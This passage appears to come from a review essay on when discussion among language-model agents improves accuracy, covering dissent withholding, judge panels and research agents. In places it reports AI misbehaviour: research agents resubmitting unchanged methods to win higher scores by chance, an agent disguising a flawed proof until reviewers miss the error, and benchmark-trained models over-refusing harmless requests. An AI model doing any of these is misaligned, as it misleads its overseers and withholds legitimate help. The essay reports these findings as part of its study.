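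(1 − c) × γ > c × a

which rearranges to

c < c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is 0.6/1.1 = 0.55. A correct minority can therefore grow if its members withhold their answer less than 55% of the time.

If agents never adopt the answers they state for show, a is 0 and the threshold is 1, so withholding slows recovery but only total withholding can prevent it. The threshold falls to 0.40 if a rises to 0.9, and to 0.17 if a stays at 0.5 but γ drops to 0.1. If reconsidering is no better than chance, γ is 0 and speaking up doesn't help. Voicing dissent only gives agents an opportunity to reconsider. Checkable steps and outside evidence raise γ by helping them reconsider in the right direction.

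The threshold requires each agent to see at least three peers, since an agent with one peer treats that peer's statement as the majority. It applies to a tiny minority in a large group, but in the team of five that Mansuri and colleagues tested, a single correct agent is 20% of the group. For teams that small, the formula is better as a guide to what matters than as an exact boundary.

### Measuring the rates

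The main experiment was a hidden profile about hiring, in which five agents had to pick the candidate with more positive findings. The shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate by three findings to one. Some agents held enough private findings to see the stronger candidate lead by five to four, while the rest saw the weaker one lead by four to three. In each of three rounds, an agent publicly named a candidate and could reveal one private finding. Agents could not make free-form arguments, so the results concern the influence of votes and disclosed facts and provide little evidence about persuasion.

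Mansuri and colleagues also asked each agent for a private answer in a separate query every round. They call this answer a "private belief", but only as a label for the measurement. They looked at rounds in which an agent's previous private answer opposed the visible majority. They estimated c from how often the agent publicly stated the majority's answer, and a from how often its new private answer then matched the majority's too. They estimated γ as the rate at which agents that saw dissent changed from a wrong private answer to a right one, minus the rate at which they changed from right to wrong. Their statistical method allowed for differences between tasks.

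These measurements are less precise than their names suggest. An agent persuaded by new evidence to change its answer counts as withholding, because its previous answer opposed the majority. γ measures how answers changed when dissent was visible, whether or not the dissent caused the change. GPT-4o-mini changed its private answers even when it saw no dissent.

Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the gain from discussion was smaller the further the withholding rate rose above the threshold. The ranking of the combinations held up when the researchers estimated the rates on half the tasks and the gains on the other half. They then tried three existing benchmarks.

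| Benchmark | What a private fact does | Withholding | Gain from discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench | Rules out a wrong option | Lowest | Large, and smaller above the threshold |
| MuSiQue | Supplies one step of a longer answer | Higher | Small, with no clear relation to the threshold |
| MedEInst | Is usually neutral, though one points to the right diagnosis | Highest | Small, and smaller above the threshold |

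Agents withheld dissent least when a private fact gave them a strong reason to disagree. Having evidence may therefore make agents more willing to voice dissent, as well as making that dissent more convincing.

The MuSiQue results fit the theory poorly. Net correction was negative in every setting, so the threshold was zero and the model predicted no recovery, yet discussion still helped a little. The researchers point out that wrong free-text answers were scattered instead of forming one rival majority, and that facts remained visible once an agent had revealed them. The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong first vote, because it doesn't account for agents pooling their private facts.

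To test cause and effect, Mansuri and colleagues had software set the public answers of four models. When it replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, the gain from discussion almost vanished. That result was nearly guaranteed, because a group that keeps repeating its majority ends with the vote it started with. The reverse test, publishing the agents' private answers, is more informative. It raised the gain for GPT-4o-mini but had little effect on the other three models, which had little hidden disagreement to reveal. Gemini 3.8 Flash's public and private answers, for example, already agreed.

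### Instructions and reasoning

The researchers also varied one part of the prompt. One version asked agents to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else, another added nothing, and a third told them that the team valued agreement and that public contradiction had serious drawbacks. As the pressure to agree increased, agents withheld disagreement more often and gained less from discussion. Changing the instruction affected withholding about as much as changing the benchmark did.

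Asking agents to voice disagreement is different from asking them to resist influence. Hao and colleagues added a prompt encouraging independence for the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Among those agents, the prompt reduced harmful changes of answer by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. An agent can state its disagreement and still consider the reply, so an instruction to voice disagreement need not reduce helpful changes.

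Models that reason step by step by default withheld less dissent than the others, but they were still above their thresholds under all three instructions because they often also adopted the majority's answer privately. Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and set it to the lowest level in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Withholding did not change consistently. Private adoption of the majority's answer fell or stayed the same, net correction rose, and the gain from discussion increased in all six models.

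This seems to conflict with the finding by Soffer and colleagues that asking models to reason halved how often they switched to a wrong answer that all their peers supported. The difference may lie in the task. An agent in a hidden-profile task can sensibly infer that peers who disagree with it have seen something it hasn't. In this experiment, that inference often led a correct agent to join a wrong majority. Reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their own choice, which left the group with less of the decisive evidence. GPT-4o-mini revealed more of that evidence and gained more from discussion, although it was worse at using the evidence. The task required only counting, so switching reasoning off could do much more harm on problems that are hard to solve without it.

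### Seven judges and 600 programs

An agent can also voice its dissent and then drop it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Yang Shu studied how a panel of seven language models from seven providers judged whether each of 600 programs was correct. The models first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In three further rounds, each model saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each one. A full set of tests determined the right answers.

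Shu also ran a fixed fifth of the tests on each program and treated the result as a vote. In each round, Shu substituted this vote for each of the seven judges' votes in turn. The 291 programs with usable verdicts throughout gave 291 × 7 = 2,037 cases per round.

| | Before discussion | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous panels | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
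| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Programs decided by one vote | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cases corrected by the test-based vote | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One round of discussion removed nearly all visible disagreement but corrected only two programs. Before the discussion, 8 of the panel's 24 errors were unanimous, and after three rounds, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous.

Shu's controls show that much of the agreement would have formed even if judges had not given in to their peers, although 96.3% of the verdicts that changed in the first round moved towards the displayed majority. The table covers the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every condition, and some of its percentages come from the paper's counts.

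| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Nothing from peers, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Having agents look again without any peers produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing peers' reasons along with their verdicts added only 4.3 points to the effect of showing verdicts alone, and part of that may be due to the longer messages. Peers had more influence on the direction of changes. When agents were shown random verdicts, 89.5% of changes still moved towards the random majority.

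Hao and colleagues independently found that much of the change in agents' answers comes from reconsidering alone. Five GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when asked to reconsider alone. Across 4,900 questions, their majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether they reconsidered alone or discussed the questions, but discussion used 57% more tokens.

Disagreement doesn't always disappear this quickly. He, Qiao and colleagues (*Minority Sentinel*, 2026) had three different models discuss 1,754 questions for two rounds, and 39% of the final votes still split two to one. The agents had different roles, including a cautious one meant to resist conformity, which may explain the contrast with Shu's panel. The lone dissenter was right in 25.5% of the split votes. A language model that read the discussion and could overturn the majority lowered accuracy overall,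 while their trained classifier, mentioned earlier, raised it on all six question sets. However, they chose the classifier's threshold for each set to maximise the gain, so the classifier would probably do less well on new questions.

### Why one vote matters only in a close decision

Replacing one judge's vote with a test result can change a majority decision only when the original margin is a single vote, however good the test is. If four of seven judges call a program correct and three call it faulty, replacing one of the four with a failed test reverses the decision. If the vote is five to two, the same replacement still leaves a four-to-three majority for "correct".

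The 8 corrections came from two programs, and in each, replacing any one of four judges reversed the decision. After one round of discussion, two programs still had one-vote margins, but the test-based vote didn't reverse either decision. From the second round on, no votes were close.

The sample makes this result fragile. Shu dropped a program as soon as any judge's reply lacked a readable verdict, which happened most often on contested programs. Of the 98 programs that started with a one-vote margin, only 12 remained after one round of discussion and only 10 in the final sample. One judge was involved in 256 of the first 277 dropped cases. Without that judge, unanimity rose similarly, from 55.4% to 95.3%, but still only 298 programs were usable. On the full 600 programs, substituting the test-based vote before discussion raised accuracy on close votes by 5.8 points, though the margin of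 error included zero.

The work is also a preprint by one author. Shu repeated the first round of discussion twice, with similar results. The same pattern appeared on 141 mathematics answers, where unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%. The rise in agreement is therefore better established than the benefit of checking early, which depends on those two programs.

### Checking before discussing

Shu recommends running external checks before agents discuss a question or even reconsider it alone. This makes sense if the check has only one vote, or if a group can check only some answers and uses disagreement to choose them. Once everyone agrees, the votes no longer show where an error might be.

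However, disagreement was a weak guide to the panel's errors in this sample. Two thirds of the panel's initial errors had split votes, but so did about 60% of all the programs. The panel was wrong on roughly 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. Close votes were a better guide: across the full 600 programs, the panel was wrong on 35% of those decided by one vote and 15% of the rest. A group that can make only a few checks would do better to start with the closest votes than to treat every disagreement alike.

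Initial agreement needs checking too, because judges can share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language model judges. By the standard formula, ten such judges carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent ones. When the judges on a panel assessing factual claims seem likely to share an error, *JuryProbe* (2026) sends the claims they accept for checking against evidence.

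Whether a check comes before or after discussion matters less when it can overrule the panel. A complete test suite would expose a faulty program equally well at either point. Shu's partial tests could not do this reliably. When they could overrule any verdict after discussion, they corrected one error and introduced two, while the panel was wrong on about 22 programs. Improving the tests would probably have helped more than running them earlier.

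A check can also inform the discussion instead of replacing a vote. Agents could answer independently, test the point they dispute, and then discuss the result. A lone correct agent would then have evidence to give the majority a reason to switch to the right answer. Shu's judges never saw the test results, so the experiment did not measure how much such a discussion would improve accuracy.

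## What this implies for AI agents that do research

Nearly all the experiments described so far used questions with known answers. AI agents that do research work on questions that nobody has answered yet. They propose hypotheses, write proofs and run experiments, and they can disagree at every stage. The earlier findings suggest an argument about when they should discuss those disagreements:

1. Discussion beats independent sampling only if something favours true claims over false ones.
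2. In research, that something is mainly a check the agents can make, or facts that only some of them have.
3. Research claims differ widely in how far agents can check them.
4. So discussion helps research agents mainly where they can check the claims they dispute.

### Objections and replies

Agents that only count one another's answers become no more accurate on average, so discussion improves accuracy only if something in it favours the truth. Researchers also want useful ideas, which discussion might produce even if the agents make as many mistakes as before. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, reports that VirSci, a team of agents that criticise one another's proposals, produces more novel and feasible hypotheses than single agents do.

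Even a wrong proof can be useful. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that the mathematician Marc Lackenby used on an open problem in group theory. The system returned a proof in which a reviewer agent had found a flaw. Lackenby noticed a clever strategy in the proof, saw how to fill the gap, and completed the proof.

The argument therefore applies only to accuracy, and discussion could sometimes be worthwhile just for the ideas it produces. But someone has to pick out the good ideas, which Lackenby could do because he knew the field. In automated systems, another model usually does this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, warns that debate scores, tournaments between ideas and reviewer agents are all forms of one model grading another.

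More varied ideas don't guarantee better results either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of small models. In one experiment, some teams started from five different ideas by human researchers. These teams at first tried a wider range of methods than teams that received no human ideas, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and their results were no better.

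Another objection is that agents may recognise the truth by judgement, without private facts or a check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work and rejected both attempts. An AI reviewer that saw only the agents' finished papers made many of the same criticisms.

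Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive, because both papers were poor. Many of the criticisms also concerned things a reader can check in the text. For example, one paper drew a general negative conclusion after testing only six hand-designed statistics.

Judgement looks weaker when the text doesn't settle the matter. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's system for generating scientific hypotheses on findings from recent biology papers, with search results filtered so that the system could not look up the answers. Its reviews had a 52.1% chance of scoring a correct hypothesis above an incorrect one (a measure called AUC), or 59.7% with guidance drawn from earlier reviews. Guessing would give 50%. Judgement therefore favoured true claims in this test,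 but only slightly.

Discussion may also break a dispute that agents can't check into parts that they can. In one type of review, a Co-Scientist agent splits a hypothesis into its assumptions, splits those again, and assesses each part separately. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a panel in which one agent proposes bold hypotheses, another assesses their feasibility, and a third looks for weaknesses. A fourth agent then condenses the exchange into two to four falsifiable hypotheses and says how to test each one.

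Criticism can lead to a decisive test. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer scored one agent's draft 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments. The agent ran a series of them, and a comparison with a rival method overturned the draft's main claim.

This objection is partly right, because agents shouldn't give up on a dispute just because they can't check it as first stated. But the gain in accuracy still comes from checking the parts, and a single agent can also list ways its claim might be wrong, as BlackSwan does before it acts. Checking the parts also doesn't settle whether they support the whole claim, so agents may confirm every assumption behind a hypothesis and still disagree about whether the hypothesis follows.

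One objection to the conclusion itself is that agents can test every answer if they have a reliable check that takes few resources. Suppose they have 20 hypotheses, five of them true, and a test that never errs. If they have the resources to run 20 tests, they don't need discussion.

If they can afford only four tests, picking hypotheses at random finds one true hypothesis on average. If discussion raises the share of true hypotheses among those they test from 25% to 40%, four tests find 1.6. But discussion also uses up some of the budget. If the share is p without discussion and q with it, discussion pays only if it costs less than

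1 − p/q

of the budget, which is 1 − 0.25/0.40 = 37.5% in this example. Agents should therefore rarely discuss whether to run a test that takes a few minutes, but a discussion could easily pay for itself before weeks of laboratory work.

Discussion should therefore help research agents most when they can check the claims they dispute, but the checks either take too many resources to run on every claim or are too incomplete to settle the dispute on their own.

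### Four disputes

Research agents might disagree about whether a proof step is valid, whether a result holds up, whether an idea is new, or whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to.

| Dispute | What would settle it | Cost | What the agents should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this proof step valid? | Redoing the step, a counterexample, or a proof checker | Often minutes for a step, but days of an expert's time for a long proof | Check the step, then discuss how to repair it |
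| Does this result hold up? | Repeating the experiment | Minutes to days of computing | Check, and discuss only unexplained differences |
| Is this idea new? | An earlier paper with the same idea, though a failed search proves little | A few searches, or many in a large field | Pool what each agent finds |
| Does this experiment measure deception? | No single test | Many experiments and expert judgement | Discuss what to test, and report what remains in dispute |

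If one agent uses a theorem in a proof and another says that the theorem's conditions don't hold, they can look up the theorem and check. On a problem in representation theory, the AI co-mathematician found the exact statements of the theorems it needed. The models that Zheng and colleagues compared it with had no access to the literature and failed to match the theorems' conditions to the problem. A program can also settle a dispute by finding a counterexample. In a project on Stirling coefficients, a computer enumeration showed that a conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2, so the agents changed it.

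Agreement among reviewer agents is weaker evidence that a proof is correct. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent that can't fix a flawed argument will sometimes revise it until the reviewers can no longer detect the error. They say this is relatively rare, but such arguments are also hard for people to untangle. A proof checker would guard against this, but it can't check the system's proofs because they are all informal. Agents can write a 20-page proof in minutes, and an expert then needs days to verify it, so agents should narrow the dispute to a particular step before asking a person to check it.

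Discussion may be most useful for repairing a proof. On Lackenby's problem, one agent had found examples that seemed to count against the conjecture but didn't disprove it. A reviewer agent then spotted a way to prove the conjecture, and the first agent switched to that method. A fresh attempt might have found the same method, so this example doesn't show that discussion was necessary.

Agents can usually settle a dispute about a result by running the experiment again. The training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. With runs that short and inexpensive, a long argument about whether a score was a fluke would be a waste.

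However, reruns are misleading if agents keep only the best result. Suppose a method's true score is 20 and its measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2. The average of ten runs will be close to 20, but the best of the ten will be about 23. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 proposed methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Agents should decide how many runs to do before seeing any results, and then report every run.

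Discussion is more useful when two runs disagree for no obvious reason. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues thought that a test on a second model had reversed its finding, until it checked the statistics and found an error. It found the error alone, but a second agent might have suggested that check sooner.

To judge whether an idea is new, agents need to know what others have published. Gottweis and colleagues tested this with ideas from 200 papers that appeared after their model's training data ended. Their reviewer agent gave these published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. Discussion among agents without search could hardly have corrected the high scores, because none of the agents would have seen the papers.

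That was an easy test of novelty because the search could find the paper each idea came from. An idea that resembles several earlier ones is harder to judge. Co-Scientist also relies on open-access papers, so it can miss work behind paywalls. Agents could divide the literature among themselves and share the closest papers they find as well as their verdicts.

Agents can then make the remaining disagreement more specific. When Co-Scientist proposed the drug KIRA6 for a form of leukaemia, its review rated the idea moderately novel, noting that researchers had already studied the drug's target in that cancer but not KIRA6 itself. Agents can check both facts, but whether a new drug for a known target counts as a new idea depends on the standard they apply. More discussion won't settle that unless someone specifies the standard.

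Agents have the least evidence to rely on when they disagree about whether an experiment measures deception. Chen and colleagues define deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. One of their agents gave the example of a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked plainly, but gives a different answer when a user offers a tip for the answer they want. Another agent could object that the model is playing along with an odd request rather than trying to mislead the user.

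The agents can check parts of this dispute. They can first ask the question without pressure, to see whether the model knows the answer, and then vary the pressure. They can also test whether a model that improves on the benchmark behaves better elsewhere. Chen and colleagues ran this second test with Petri, a tool in which one model stages difficult conversations with the model under test and a judge model scores its behaviour. The deception score, where lower is safer, was 8.1 for a training method near the bottom of the benchmark ranking, 5.4 for one in the middle, and 5.7 for the top-ranked method.

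The benchmark and audit results therefore matched when comparing poor methods with middling ones, but not when comparing middling methods with the best one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may be unable to produce more improvement, that small models may already be as safe as they can become, or that the gains may continue too slowly for the experiment to detect. Agents could design experiments to test these explanations.

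But the two measures could agree without either of them measuring deception, since both might reward some other behaviour. HarmBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, also rewarded excessive refusal. Among methods trained to do well on it, those that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 28.6% for the rest. A high score on HarmBench alone could mean that the model refused almost everything. Chen and colleagues could detect this because they also tested harmless requests.

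Discussion could help agents think of such alternative explanations, but it helps them much less in deciding whether they have ruled out every important one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks of this kind, and that people and agents may both miss systematic errors and become falsely confident. A unanimous vote that an experiment measures deception would therefore be poor evidence that it does. The agents should report which explanations they tested and which they could not rule out, and leave the final judgement to people.

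### What existing research systems show

Four recent studies describe agents that do substantial research. Their agents exchange different things and have different checks.

| Study | What agents read from one another | Checks | Closest test of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottweis and colleagues | Hypotheses, reviews and summaries of common faults | Web search and databases, then laboratory tests | Two ways for one agent to compare ideas |
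| Zheng and colleagues | Reports and reviewers' objections, over several rounds | Program runs and literature search, but no proof checker | The whole system against its base model |
| Chen and colleagues | Methods, code and scores on a shared forum | A separate evaluator, with one hidden benchmark | One run with the forum and one without |
| Kirgis and colleagues | AI reviews of a draft paper | Further experiments, then grading by human experts | None |

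Co-Scientist uses the word "debate" more than the other systems do, but its debates are simulated. An agent writes an exchange between imagined experts to develop a hypothesis or choose between two. The agents also use one another's reviews, and one agent summarises recurring faults for the rest.

Gottweis and colleagues compared these simulated debates with simply telling a model to pick the better of two ideas. On 2,000 ordinary pairs, debate was no more accurate with an older Gemini model, but it was more accurate with a newer model. On 1,800 pairs of highly ranked ideas, debate was more accurate with both models. It also nearly eliminated the older model's tendency to prefer whichever idea came second. Writing out the arguments on both sides seems to make a model a better judge, but the experiment doesn't show whether agents that talk to one another do better than agents that work separately.

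Co-Scientist's laboratory results do not isolate the effect of discussion either. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. One of three less conventional suggestions clearly worked. Laboratory tests are much stronger checks than a model's opinion, but these took place after the agents had finished. They tested the whole system together with the specialists' choices, with no comparison drugs from a version without debate. When experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, although random ranking would give an average of 2.5.

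The AI co-mathematician holds discussions in the sense used here. An agent submits a report, several reviewer agents raise objections, and the agent revises the report until every reviewer approves. On one combinatorics problem, the reviewers found several logical errors through spot checks, and the agents corrected them. In other cases, the agents never reached agreement, and their reasoning got worse as they kept revising.

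The system solved 48% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, solved 19%. But the system also had several lines of work running in parallel, a literature search and its own programming tools. It could write an unlimited amount of text, while the usual test of single models sets a limit. The reviews may therefore account for much of the improvement or very little.

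The agents in Chen and colleagues' system mostly share results and don't argue about them, which is closer to pooling private facts than to debate. Each agent posts its method, code and score on a forum, and the others can build on them. The scores come from a separate evaluator, so an agent can see which methods worked without trusting another agent's opinion.

Chen and colleagues also tested the agents without access to one another's results. On sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with access and 17.1% without it. Each figure comes from a single run. In a similar test of the literature review, the starting figure was 29.4% instead of 23.3%, a difference about as large as the apparent effect of sharing results. Chen and colleagues call the result only suggestive. If the effect is real, it supports sharing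 results, but it doesn't show that arguing about them would add anything.

In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, reviewers commented on drafts and the agents revised them. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so they could have tested more of the criticisms. Without a version that had no reviews, we can't tell whether the feedback improved the papers. But the results show that agents can fail to change course even when they receive sound criticism and have the means to act on it.

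None of the four studies compares agents that discuss with agents that work separately under the same checks and computing budget. The conclusion about research agents is therefore an inference from the benchmark studies in earlier sections. Those benchmark results may not carry over fully to research, because most of the studies used short questions with a single right answer, and many used small models.

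A direct test could adapt Chen and colleagues' system, which already has a forum and a hidden benchmark. One set of teams would work separately, another would share only results, and a third would share results and discuss them, all with the same total budget. The researchers would classify the disputed claims beforehand by how fully agents could check them and how much work that would take, and would repeat each condition many times. If discussion helped just as much with claims the agents could not check, the argument would be wrong.
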